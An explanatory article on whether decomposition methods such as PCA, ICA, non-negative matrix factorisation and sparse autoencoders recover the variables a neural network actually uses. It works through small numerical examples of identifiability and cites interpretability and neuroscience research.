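# Do PCA, matrix factorisation and sparse dictionaries recover the variables a neural network computes with?

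## What does it mean to recover a variable that a network uses?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good. Developers choose the procedure and the data, but they do not write the steps that the trained network follows to turn an input into an output, and in most cases they do not know them. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out those steps by examining the network's internals.

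A common way to study a neural network is to run it on many inputs, record its internal activity, and break the recordings into simpler parts with a statistical method, mainly principal component analysis (PCA), non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) or sparse dictionary learning. The practice dates back to at least 1991, when Jeffrey Elman applied PCA to the internal states of a small network that processed sentences word by word (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Neuroscientists do much the same with recordings from brains. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the hope that structure in the activity corresponds to structure in the computation. Judging whether it does requires first defining what it would mean for one of these parts to be right.

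### Activations, directions and superposition

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero), and passes the results on. The list a layer produces for one input is called its activation vector, and it has one entry for each neuron. A layer with d neurons therefore maps each input to a point in d-dimensional space, and ten thousand inputs give a cloud of ten thousand points.

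A direction in that space gives each neuron a fixed weight. We calculate an activation vector's value along a direction by multiplying each entry by its neuron's weight and adding the results. For example, the value of (5, 10) along (0.6, 0.8) is 3 + 8 = 11. Directions matter because a neuron in the next layer computes this kind of weighted sum before its nonlinearity, so the next layer can retrieve whatever a layer stores along a direction in one step.

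The obvious candidates for meaningful directions are the neurons themselves, and early work studied them one at a time. But many neurons, in brains as well as in artificial networks, respond to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. For example, two neurons can store three features along directions 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a following neuron that replaces negative values with zero removes the two false readings. When the first and second features are present together, both at strength 1, their readings drop to 0.5. The scheme therefore works only if features rarely occur at the same time, which is what researchers mean when they call features sparse.

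Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to unrelated concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own, and that dictionary methods can return interpretable directions even where there is no superposition.

All the methods share one general form. A decomposition writes each activation vector as a weighted sum of components:

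h(x) ≈ α₁(x)φ₁ + α₂(x)φ₂ + … + αₖ(x)φₖ

Here h(x) is the activation vector for input x. The components φ₁ to φₖ are directions that stay the same for every input, and αᵢ(x) is the weight, or value, of component i on input x. For n inputs, the activations form an n-by-d table H, which becomes an n-by-k table of values times a k-by-d table of components.

This formula alone does not determine a unique set of components. If H equals A times Φ, it also equals AM times M⁻¹Φ for every invertible k-by-k matrix M, and each M gives different components with exactly the same fit. Each method therefore adds a constraint. PCA requires perpendicular components ranked by how much the data vary along them. NMF allows no negative numbers. Sparse dictionary learning allows more components than dimensions, but only a few can be nonzero on any one input. The components are identifiable if the data and the constraint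 together leave only one answer, up to harmless changes such as order and scale. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes this as recovery up to a well-characterised equivalence class. None of the three constraints takes into account what the rest of the network does with the activations.

### Three senses of recovery

The goal is to recover computational variables, which are quantities that the network computes and that its later steps use to produce the output. A quantity that is present in the activations but that no later step uses does not qualify. A computational variable doesn't need a meaning that a person would recognise. For example, a loop counter in a program is a variable, though it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a similar standard for a mechanistic explanation, which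 has to describe internal variables and causal pathways, predict behaviour on new examples, and be testable by intervention, that is, by changing something inside the running system and observing the output.

Most of the literature uses the word "feature" here, but with several meanings. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* lists four: single neurons, directions, elements of a learned dictionary, and parts of a circuit. Barez and colleagues require a feature both to predict a concept and to causally influence the behaviour that goes with it. Yet researchers usually call the elements of a newly trained dictionary features before anyone has checked either condition. It is safer to call whatever a method returns a component and then ask whether it matches a computational variable, which can have three different answers for the same component.

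A component recovers a variable's direction if it points the same way as the variable does. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) distinguishes a feature vector, which gives the direction and strength with which a layer encodes a feature, from a feature activation, a single number for how much of the feature is present in one input. Recovering the direction concerns only the feature vector.

A component has **the right values** if its value rises and falls with the variable across inputs. It can have the right direction without the right values. In the example with three directions in a plane, projecting the activations onto the exact directions gives 0.5 for a variable whose true strength is 1. A component can also have the right values but the wrong direction. If two variables are equal on every recorded input, a component along the sum of their directions has exactly the values of the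 first variable, but pushing the activations along it changes both variables.

A recovered quantity has **the right causal role** if later steps in the network read it and use it in the way the researcher claims. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish information a system merely represents from information it uses. In human vision, experimenters can decode an object's category from activity across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Language models likewise encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require.

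Intervening on a component gives better evidence of what it contributes, but does not settle the question. Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance (disturbing it changes behaviour) from its causal role (what it contributes). In their example, suddenly silencing one song region in a zebra finch disrupts singing at once, while permanently destroying the same region causes a deficit from which the bird recovers. The sudden silencing also disturbs other circuits, so the disruption is weak evidence of what the region itself does. In artificial networks, switching off an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in a text) can instead understate the head's normal contribution, because later parts of the network sometimes compensate.

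### A layer that stores a and b, and a next layer that reads a + b

A good description of a layer's activity can be far from the quantity the network uses. In a small example, a layer has two neurons that hold independent quantities a and b, both with mean zero. The variance (average squared distance from the mean) is 4 for a and 1 for b. The next layer uses only the sum a + b, and the output depends on nothing else.

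PCA finds the direction along which the data vary most. The variance at an angle θ from the first axis is 4cos²θ + sin²θ, which is largest at θ = 0. The first component is therefore a, which accounts for 80% of the total variance. The second, perpendicular to it, is b, which accounts for the other 20%. Together they reproduce every activation vector exactly, so the explained variance, the share of the variation that a decomposition reproduces, is 100%.

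The next layer reads the direction at 45 degrees. The variance along that direction is 2.5, neither the largest nor the smallest, so no rule based on variance would select it.

| Direction | Variance along it | Share of the variance of a + b that it predicts | Change in a + b after a push of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, the first PCA component | 4 | 80% | 1 |
| b, the second PCA component | 1 | 20% | 1 |
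| the diagonal of a + b | 2.5 | 100% | 1.41 |
| the diagonal of a − b | 2.5 | 36% | 0 |

The network does not use a − b, the variable in the last row. Changing a − b while holding a + b fixed leaves the output unchanged. But a − b has a correlation of 0.6 with a + b, because a varies more than b and accounts for most of the variation in both. A researcher who looked only for correlations with the output would find one here and could easily mistake it for evidence that the network uses a − b.

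The first row can mislead in a different way. Fixing a at its mean removes 80% of the output's variance, which is a large causal effect that a paper could report truthfully. This establishes that a is causally relevant in the sense of Hu and colleagues, but not that a is the quantity the next layer uses. The output depends on a only through the sum, so raising a by 1 and lowering b by 1 leaves it unchanged.

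In this example, PCA finds the correct directions and values for what the layer stores, but it doesn't identify what the network goes on to use. The same limit applies to any method that takes only the layer's activations as input. If we change only the next layer, so that it reads a alone, b alone, or a − 3b, the recorded activations stay the same, so the method must return the same components for all of these networks. At most one of those components can be the quantity in use, and which one, if any, depends on weights that the method never receives.

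### A convenient description, or the signals the circuit computes with

Neuroscientists faced this problem early because they usually have recordings but no wiring diagram. *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* (Humphries, 2020) treats recordings of N neurons over T time steps as a table with T rows and N columns. Researchers compress the N columns to d columns, where d is much smaller than N. Each new column is a pattern of activity that many neurons share. Humphries distinguishes two attitudes to these columns.

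On the weak principle, dimension reduction is a convenient tool that implies nothing about how the brain works. It reduces thousands of traces to a handful, removes fluctuations specific to single neurons, and lets the researcher study what information the population carries. On the strong principle, these few traces are the signals the circuit computes with. The brain is then a d-dimensional system implemented by N unreliable neurons. A neuron that fires just before a mouse turns left contributes a lot to the joint trajectory that represents "left", but is not itself "tuned" to left turns.

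Finding a low number of dimensions is compatible with both attitudes. Humphries points out that researchers can find a low-dimensional representation without this meaning that the brain uses it. He asks for causal manipulation, and his best example comes from the leech. Some of its neurons behave very differently depending on whether the nerve cord is producing swimming or crawling, yet forcing their activity up or down did not change which of the two occurred. Manipulating another neuron, the one that contributed most to separating the two behaviours in the low-dimensional description, did bias the outcome. He adds that even this is not conclusive, because stimulation can upset dynamics elsewhere. He thinks the brain has both kinds of circuit, with the best evidence for the strong principle in systems that control simple movements or track simple quantities such as heading.

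Researchers who study artificial networks draw a parallel distinction between features of the activations and features of the model. Features of the activations show the statistical structure of the recordings. One proposed definition is the decomposition of each layer that describes its activations in the fewest bits. Features of the model are the quantities around which the network's own computation is organised. The proposed definition is the decomposition of the whole network that gives the simplest graph of how its features depend on one another. This graph has a node for each feature and an arrow wherever one feature helps to compute another, and it is simple if it has few arrows and separate modules for separate jobs.

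The second definition gives the desired answer on the small example. Suppose a and b each come from one input. A graph with nodes for a and b needs four arrows, two in and two out. A graph with a single node for a + b needs only three, and can leave out a − b because no later step uses it. But the second definition is hard to apply to a real network, since one would have to compare whole graphs before knowing which features to put in them. The first definition needs only the recordings, which probably explains much of the field's practice. Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field concentrates on activations and pays little attention to how the weights produce their structure. Using the first definition instead does no harm when both definitions pick out the same features, but they may not, for instance when the data lie on a curve that no later step takes into account.

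### Does a network have one correct set of variables?

The discussion so far has assumed that there is a fact about which variables a network uses, and this is open to doubt. The strongest form of the assumption, the strong feature hypothesis, is that the network represents everything as directions, so that an activation vector is only a sum of them, and that each direction has one meaning, which a person can understand without looking at the rest of the network. If both claims were true, a long enough list of directions would completely describe the network.

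A much weaker claim, that some concepts have directions, has decent support. Barez and colleagues cite simple classifiers that successfully read concepts from activations, and experiments that change a model's behaviour by adding a single direction. Such examples do not establish the stronger claim, however many there are. They also cite counterexamples to the stronger claim, such as features that occupy several interacting dimensions.

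One difficulty is deciding how finely to divide concepts into variables. For example, "dog" could be a single variable, or each breed could have its own. Larger dictionaries keep dividing concepts, and Sharkey and colleagues note that the limit is one component for every data point, which reconstructs all the data without explaining it. They add that the field has no satisfactory formal definition of a feature, which makes it hard to say at what dictionary size the dividing should stop.

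A deeper objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something without representing it explicitly. Suppose a chess player chooses a move by consulting a mental picture of the board. Something must still choose a move from the picture, and if that also works by consulting a representation, the same problem arises again. The chain has to end in machinery that behaves in the right way without consulting anything further. Similarly, a chess program may prefer one move to another because of a search through hundreds of later positions, and there may be no single place in the program that holds the reason. Nobody knows whether much of what a language model does is tacit in this way. To the extent that it is, there is no variable for a decomposition of activations to find, however good the method.

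Researchers must also choose a level of description. The same part of a network can be described by how it routes information or by the structure of its weight matrices, and both descriptions may agree with every causal test. Barez and colleagues leave open whether researchers should expect a unique mechanistic description at all. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the unit of explanation, whether a neuron, direction or circuit, as a hypothesis that evidence at other levels can overturn.

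Even the layer with a and b has some of this ambiguity. We can say that the next layer reads a + b, or that it reads a and b and adds them. The two descriptions predict the same result for every intervention on the layer, so no experiment on it can distinguish them, and preferring the first amounts to preferring the simpler graph. Both imply that equal and opposite changes to a and b leave the output unchanged. That claim is true or false of the network whatever we call its variables. The PCA components explain 100% of the variance but contain no information about whether the claim is true.

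## What do PCA and non-negative matrix factorisation find, and when is it the truth?

In the example with a and b, PCA returned exactly what the layer stored but missed what the next layer read. Getting the stored variables right depended on a and b being uncorrelated, each having its own neuron, and a varying more than b. When one of these conditions fails, PCA can get the stored variables wrong too.

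Theorists work out when a method succeeds by assuming that hidden variables generated the activations and asking whether the method would recover them. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) models concepts as random variables from an unknown distribution that belongs to a known family. Any guarantee then depends on having assumed the right family. "Truth" here means the variables that generated the activations, whether or not a later layer uses them.

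### Principal component analysis

PCA starts from the n-by-d table of activations H and has four steps.

1. Subtract each neuron's mean from its column, so that the cloud of points is centred on zero.
2. Compute the covariance matrix C = HᵀH / n. This d-by-d table has each neuron's variance on the diagonal and, everywhere else, the covariance of a pair of neurons (the average product of their centred values).
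3. Find the eigenvectors of C, which are the directions v for which Cv = λv. The number λ is the eigenvalue, and it equals the variance of the data along v.
4. Sort the eigenvectors by eigenvalue, largest first, and keep the first k.

As Wu and Pillow explain in *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication* (2025), this gives the best k-dimensional approximation to the data in terms of squared error. That is a guarantee about fit. To see what it implies about the generating variables, suppose that every activation vector is a sum s₁φ₁ + s₂φ₂, where φ₁ and φ₂ are fixed directions of length 1, and s₁ and s₂ are uncorrelated variables with variances σ₁² and σ₂². Multiplying the first direction by the covariance matrix gives

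Cφ₁ = σ₁²φ₁ + σ₂²(φ₁·φ₂)φ₂

If the directions are perpendicular, φ₁·φ₂ is zero, so the last term vanishes. Then φ₁ and φ₂ are eigenvectors, and their eigenvalues are the variances of s₁ and s₂. PCA therefore returns the generating directions, as long as the two variances differ. If they are equal, every direction in the plane of φ₁ and φ₂ has the same variance, and the pair the software returns is arbitrary.

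PCA also needs the other two conditions. Its components are always perpendicular and their values are always uncorrelated, so it can't return variables that lack either property. For example, suppose two variables each have their own neuron and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The components are then the two diagonals between the neuron axes, with variances of 1.5 and 0.5, and neither is one of the variables.

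Overlapping directions cause the same problem even when the variables are independent. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent with mean zero and variance 1, and let a layer of two neurons store s₁ along (1, 0) and s₂ along (0.6, 0.8), so that the activation vector is (s₁ + 0.6s₂, 0.8s₂). The neurons have variances 1.36 and 0.64 and covariance 0.48, so their covariance matrix has eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4, with eigenvectors along (2, 1) and (1, −2). The first component explains 80% of the variance. PCA therefore finds the sum and difference of the two variables instead of the variables themselves, since the first component is 0.89(s₁ + s₂) and the second is 0.45(s₁ − s₂).

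The first component shares only half its variance with either variable, even though it scores well on cosine similarity, a common measure. Its cosine similarity with each true direction is 0.89, where 1 would mean the same direction. More data would not help, because the covariance matrix in this example is already exact.

PCA does recover the plane that contains the variables. If the same two variables lay along two directions in a layer of 1,000 neurons, with no other variation, the first two components would span that plane exactly. A researcher could then correctly report that the activity is two-dimensional and still be wrong about which directions in the plane correspond to the variables.

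### Independent component analysis

PCA fails here because the covariance matrix doesn't contain enough information to separate s₁ from s₂. After whitening, which rescales the data so that the variance is 1 in every direction, the true variables lie along perpendicular directions, but every rotation of the axes gives the same covariance matrix. If the variables are Gaussian (bell-shaped), no method can do better, because the covariance matrix fully determines the distribution of centred Gaussian data. For other variables, independent component analysis (ICA), which *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) credits to Comon in 1994, also uses the shape of the distribution. A sum of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so ICA rotates the axes until the values along them are as far from Gaussian as possible. Suppose s₁ and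 s₂ each equal 1 or −1 with equal probability. Excess kurtosis, a measure of shape that is 0 for a Gaussian, is −2 for each variable but only −1 for their sum and their difference. Rotating the whitened PCA components by 45 degrees brings the excess kurtosis of each to −2 and recovers s₁ and s₂, up to order and sign.

This works if the variables are independent, at most one of them is Gaussian, and there are no more of them than neurons, which excludes superposition. Even so, ICA may be more useful on language models than its reputation as a weak baseline suggests. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) trace part of that reputation to unreliable fitting. With one million raw activations per layer, only 2 of the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, met the usual stopping rule. When they scaled every activation vector to length 1 and accepted a layer once 95% of its components had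 settled, 10 layers passed.

They then sampled 150 components from three small language models, and annotators found a usable label for 142. The annotators tested labels on matched sentences: a component labelled "gaming language" scored 21.5 on a piece of video-game advice and 0.2 on a grammatically similar sentence about a dinner. ICA also beat PCA at sparse probing, in which a simple classifier detects a concept from a few components. These results are decent evidence that distance from Gaussian is a better guide to readable directions than variance is. They are weaker evidence about the generating variables, which nobody knows for these models. Liu and Han also found that the least Gaussian components tended to need the least preceding text to activate, so ICA may be biased towards patterns tied to single words or short phrases, which are also the easiest to label.

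### Non-negative matrix factorisation

NMF drops the requirement of perpendicular components and instead forbids negative numbers. Given a table H with no negative entries, it minimises

‖H − AΦ‖², subject to A ≥ 0 and Φ ≥ 0

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries, A holds the k values for each input, and Φ holds the k components. PCA can overshoot with one component and cancel the excess with another. NMF has no way to subtract, so whatever a component adds has to be present in the activations already. This is why its inventors hoped that the components would be the parts of an object.

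Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, start from positive numbers and alternate two updates:

A ← A × (HΦᵀ) / (AΦΦᵀ)

Φ ← Φ × (AᵀH) / (AᵀAΦ)

The multiplication sign and the division act on each entry separately. With single numbers H = 6, A = 1 and Φ = 2, the reconstruction AΦ is 2, which is too small. The first update multiplies A by (6 × 2) / (1 × 2 × 2) = 3, and the reconstruction becomes 6. No entry can become negative, because the updates only multiply by non-negative factors.

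Lee and Seung proved that the procedure never increases the error from one step to the next. They did not prove that it reaches the best solution, which they consider unrealistic to expect of any algorithm for this problem. Finding the best Φ is easy when A is fixed, and vice versa. But the joint problem, unlike PCA, has local optima, so different random starts can lead to different components.

### When only one factorisation fits

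Even a perfect fit does not show that non-negative matrix factorisation has found the true components. Replacing A with AM and Φ with M⁻¹Φ fits the data equally well for any invertible matrix M that leaves no negative numbers in either product, and some of these matrices may do more than reorder and rescale the components.

A layer of three neurons shows how this can happen. Suppose the layer stores two parts, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and every recorded input contains both, with strengths of either 2 and 1 or 1 and 2. The activation vectors are then (2, 1, 3) and (1, 2, 3). The true parts reproduce these vectors exactly, but so do the components (3, 1, 4) and (1, 3, 4), each of which mixes the two parts. The recorded vectors would also work as components.

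Adding two inputs that contain one part each, with activation vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), makes the factorisation unique. Two components that reproduce all the data must lie in the plane of the true parts, so each has the form (c, d, c + d), with c and d non-negative. The vector (1, 0, 1) is zero on the second neuron, where nothing can cancel a positive contribution. Any component used to build this vector must therefore have d = 0, which makes it a multiple of the first part. By the same argument, the other component is a multiple of the second part.

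This worked because each part had a neuron that the other part never activated, and each part was absent from some input. Donoho and Stodden's *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* proves that the factorisation is unique under similar conditions, for sets of images in which every part takes one of several positions. Each part in each position must have a pixel of its own (separability), and the set must contain every combination of positions. The two-direction layer from the PCA example violates separability, since (0.6, 0.8) also activates the only neuron that (1, 0) uses. Even if s₁ and s₂ are never negative and sometimes occur alone, NMF can fit that layer perfectly with (1, 0) and (0, 1).

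Donoho and Stodden tested their theorem with Lee and Seung's program on 256 drawings of a swimmer with a torso and four limbs, each limb in one of four positions. NMF found all 16 limb positions but did not isolate the torso, which appeared faintly in several of the limb components. The torso breaks the theorem's conditions because it is in every drawing. Each drawing shows a given limb in exactly one position, so adding the torso to the components for all four positions of that limb reproduces it in every drawing without a separate component. A quantity that is active on every input to a neural network could spread across other components in the same way.

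The drawings also violate ICA's assumption that the variables are independent. The variables here are limb positions, and a limb can be in only one position at a time. So neither NMF nor ICA is simply stronger than the other.

Other authors apply the word "separability" to the values instead of the components, meaning that for every component, some input must contain it alone. In aerial image analysis, this is the pure-pixel assumption that each material on the ground appears alone in some pixel (*Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition*, 2025). A researcher who accepts this assumption can require the components to be among the recorded vectors, which removes the remaining ambiguity in the two-direction layer.

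A weaker condition, called "sufficiently scattered", doesn't require any input to contain a component alone. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) describes it geometrically. With three components, for example, the values meet it if the inputs include every pair mixed 3 to 1 and 1 to 3, with the third component absent. According to *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017), Huang and colleagues proved that the factorisation is unique if both tables are sufficiently scattered. But this is unlikely in practice, according to *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022), because the components often don't meet the condition, even though the values often do because they are sparse. In a neural network, the components would need zeros on enough neurons, which a researcher can't check directly without knowing the true components.

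Many layers also produce negative activations, which ordinary NMF cannot represent. Barez and colleagues note that researchers therefore mostly use semi-NMF, which allows negative numbers in the components but not in the values. This makes the ambiguity worse because, as Donoho and Stodden point out, non-negative values alone never determine the components, since one can always choose a wider set of directions that encloses the same data.

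### The number of components

Adding components in PCA leaves the earlier ones unchanged, but in NMF, changing the number of components, k, can change all of them. If we fit the data from the three-neuron layer with one component, that component has to be a compromise between the two parts. If we allow three, the vector (1, 1, 2), which is the sum of the two parts, can become a component. The fit is still perfect, but the factorisation is no longer unique.

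Reconstruction error cannot identify the right number of components, k, because the best achievable error never rises as k grows. Researchers therefore need another criterion, and their choice affects what they find. *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026), which classifies images using NMF components, tries every k from 6 to 16. Its score is higher when the image patches that most strongly activate a component come from a single class, and lower when the components cover the classes unevenly. This is a reasonable criterion for building a classifier, but a poor test of whether the components are variables of the original network, which may well use quantities that many classes share.

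### NMF in image networks

Image classifiers were a natural place to try NMF because many of them replace negative numbers with zero after each layer. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) applied it to the classifier GoogLeNet. A layer of GoogLeNet runs the same detectors at every position in the image, so one image gives a table with a row for each position and a column for each detector. NMF reduces this table to a few groups of detectors, each with a map of where in the image it is active.

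Olah and colleagues wanted a display that a person could take in, since a layer has tens of thousands of neurons. They accepted that NMF groups reproduce the activations less efficiently than unconstrained ones, but preferred the NMF groups because in their experience these seemed "more independent and semantically meaningful". They also computed new groups for every image and warned against reusing them on another. This makes the groups hard to interpret as computational variables, which should keep the same direction from one image to the next. Olah and colleagues noted that the result depends on which table one factorises. Factorising activations prioritises what the network detected, whereas factorising gradients (how much the output would change with each activation) prioritises what would change its behaviour.

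Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, turned the idea into a method for explaining individual classifications. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes how CRAFT divides the network into a first part, which turns an image into non-negative activations, and a second part, which turns these activations into the prediction. CRAFT factorises the activations into concepts, splits concepts into sub-concepts, estimates how important each one is to the prediction, and maps it onto the image. In one example, the network ResNet50 classified a picture of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts were "dirt" and "ski pants", which Fel and colleagues connect to photographs of people digging or clearing snow. This explanation is plausible and could easily be tested, for example by covering the dirt and running the network again. But estimating a concept's importance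 after the factorisation does not show that NMF divided the activations correctly.

*FACE* (2025) raises a related objection, that NMF concepts may not match how the classifier makes decisions, and adds the classifier's predictions to the objective. This should discourage factorisations that lose information the classifier uses. But it can't remove the ambiguity if the added term depends only on the reconstructed activations, because replacing A and Φ with AM and M⁻¹Φ leaves the reconstruction, and therefore every prediction made from it, unchanged.

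### Factorising similarities instead of activations

A more recent method factorises the similarities between inputs rather than the activations themselves (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026, *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*). It approximates a table S, which gives the similarity of every pair of inputs, as S ≈ WWᵀ, where W is a non-negative table with a row for each input and a column for each dimension. Two inputs are then similar to the extent that they have high values on the same dimensions.

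In simulations with known dimensions, the method recovered them accurately when each item belonged to only a few, and less accurately as the dimensions became more diffuse and overlapping. Mahner and colleagues choose the number of dimensions by hiding some similarities and predicting them from the rest. The usual version of this test favours too many dimensions, because the similarities depend on one another so strongly that the visible ones can almost determine the hidden ones. They therefore fit the model to a sparse selection of the similarities, and in the simulations this estimated the number of dimensions better than two standard methods. They also warn that surplus dimensions can look semantically coherent when they reflect only noise, so a readable label does not prove that a component is real.

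They applied the method to seven data sets, including human similarity judgements, recordings from monkey visual cortex, and the activations of CLIP, a network trained on images and text. It found between 2 and 268 dimensions depending on the data set, including colour and animacy in CLIP. The dimensions were similar across 30 random starts, with an average reliability above 0.82 in every data set. Those from a word-association data set also predicted separate human ratings of words, with correlations from 0.59 for familiarity to 0.84 for how pleasant a word is. So the dimensions are reproducible and carry information beyond the similarities used to find them, but neither result tests whether CLIP or the monkey's brain uses them.

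The method also loses the orientation of the activations. Rotating all the activation vectors together leaves their similarities unchanged, so W contains a value for each input but no direction in activation space. This matters in a trained network, where the orientation isn't arbitrary because the next layer's computation depends on particular directions. Mahner and colleagues regard the loss as an advantage because it removes arbitrary features of the measurements.

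## What does sparse dictionary learning find, and when is it the truth?

PCA and ICA return at most as many components as a layer has neurons, so they can't recover features in superposition. Sparse dictionary learning can in principle, if only a few features are active on any one input.

Sparse dictionary learning comes from research on vision. In 1996, Olshausen and Field looked for a set of patterns that could reproduce any small patch of a natural photograph when only a few were added together. The learned patterns are Gabor functions, which are small striped patches, each with its own position, orientation and stripe width (Hillar and Sommer, 2011, *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*). Many cells in the primary visual cortex respond best to patterns like these.

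For activation vectors, the objective is to minimise

‖h − (α₁φ₁ + … + αₘφₘ)‖² + λ(|α₁| + … + |αₘ|)

summed over all inputs. Here m, the number of directions in the dictionary, is larger than d, the number of neurons. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which adds up the sizes of the values, and λ sets its weight. Every direction must have length 1, since otherwise the algorithm could lower the penalty by making directions longer and values smaller. The classical procedure alternates between two steps: it finds the best values for each input with the directions fixed, then improves the directions with the values fixed.

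Ideally, researchers would limit L0, the number of nonzero values. But finding the sparsest code is NP-hard, as Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) point out in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. The L1 penalty is an easier substitute, but it shrinks the values it keeps. If one feature is present at strength 1, the objective is (1 − α)² + λα, which is smallest at α = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the code contains 0.9 instead of 1.

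### Sparse autoencoders

Classical sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for every input, which is slow when there are hundreds of millions of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces that search with an encoder that computes all the values in one step, and a decoder that adds up the directions:

α = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = α₁φ₁ + … + αₘφₘ + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each latent has a row of W, which determines when it is active, and a direction φ, which it contributes to the reconstruction ĥ. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions together, usually with the same objective as before. For example, in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) trained an SAE with 16,896 latents on a 768-dimensional layer of GPT-2 Small. After training on 406 million tokens (words or pieces of words), the SAE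 had an average of 36 active latents per token.

Newer versions mostly drop the L1 penalty and enforce sparsity in other ways.

- A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values on each input and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses L0 directly.
- A BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest values across a whole batch of inputs. As Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, this fixes only the average sparsity, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one.
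- A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent a threshold. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged.
- A Matryoshka SAE arranges its latents in nested groups. The smallest group has to reconstruct the activations alone, then the next larger group, and so on. This discourages the general latents in the small groups from leaving part of their job to more specific ones. It still needs one of the other rules to make the values sparse.

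All of these versions require someone to choose how sparse the code should be, either directly or through a penalty. This choice affects what the features represent as well as efficiency, since *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) finds that SAEs mix correlated features when L0 is too low or too high.

### Unique codes for a known dictionary

Even when we know the true directions, it can be impossible to tell which are active. Consider a layer of two neurons with the four directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The activation vector (1.4, 0.2) equals 1.4 times the first direction plus 0.2 times the second. It also equals the third direction plus the fourth. Both codes are exact and have two active elements. Minimising the L1 norm would select the first code, which has a norm of 1.6 rather than 2, even if the second one generated the data.

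Whether such ambiguities arise depends on how much the directions overlap. The coherence μ of a dictionary is the largest overlap, in absolute value, between any two of its unit-length directions. A code with k active elements is the only one that sparse if

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

To see why, suppose two different codes, each with at most k active elements, give the same activation vector. Subtracting one from the other gives a weighted sum of at most 2k directions that equals zero. If we rescale this sum so that the largest weight is 1, the other directions, at most 2k − 1 of them, must cancel the one with the largest weight. Each can cancel at most μ of it, so (2k − 1)μ must be at least 1, which the inequality rules out.

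But μ can't be very small when there are many more directions than dimensions. With 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, the squared overlaps between all pairs, counting each direction with itself, must add up to at least 3,200²/100 = 102,400. The directions' overlaps with themselves account for 3,200 of this, which leaves 99,200 for about 10.2 million other pairs, or 0.0097 on average. The largest overlap between different directions is therefore at least √0.0097, or about 0.098. This is the Welch bound, and it means the guarantee covers at most 5 active elements. If the directions are random, the largest overlap will be around 0.5 because there are so many pairs, and the guarantee covers only one active element.

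This worst-case result, however, must hold for every combination of directions, including the two that overlap most, even if these are never active together. Most combinations in a random dictionary are much easier to tell apart. Compressed sensing theory shows that the number of dimensions needed typically grows only in proportion to k ln(m/k). *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which recovery improved sharply at about d = 2k ln(m/k). For m = 3,200 directions in d = 100 dimensions, that allows about k = 8 active elements.

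The difference is larger for realistic sizes. With 16,896 directions in 768 dimensions, as in the GPT-2 example, the worst-case guarantee covers at most 14 active latents, while the typical-case formula allows about 69. The SAE's average of 36 is between the two, so a unique code is plausible, but only if the dictionary is roughly like a random one. The directions a network learns may well be more clustered.

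Requiring non-negative values also helps. The three directions 120 degrees apart in the earlier superposition example have μ = 0.5, so the guarantee covers only one active element. When φ₁ and φ₂ are both present at strength 1, the activation vector equals −φ₃, so using φ₃ alone with a value of −1 gives a sparser code. If we forbid negative values, (1, 1, 0) is the only code with at most two active elements.

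### When the dictionary itself is unique

In practice researchers don't know the directions and have to learn them from the same data. Hillar and Sommer proved that this problem can still have only one solution. Their theorem requires enough varied data, and it requires that no two different codes with at most k active elements give the same activation vector (the spark condition). The example with four directions failed this second requirement. If both requirements hold, any dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data exactly, with at most k active elements per input, must be the true one up to the order and scale of its elements.

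When k = 1, only one feature is present at a time, so every activation vector lies along a true direction, and a learned direction must lie along one too. When k = 2, the activation vectors for inputs that contain features 1 and 2 fill a plane, and those for inputs that contain features 1 and 3 fill another. The two planes meet in a line, which is the direction of feature 1. Larger k works similarly, with more dimensions.

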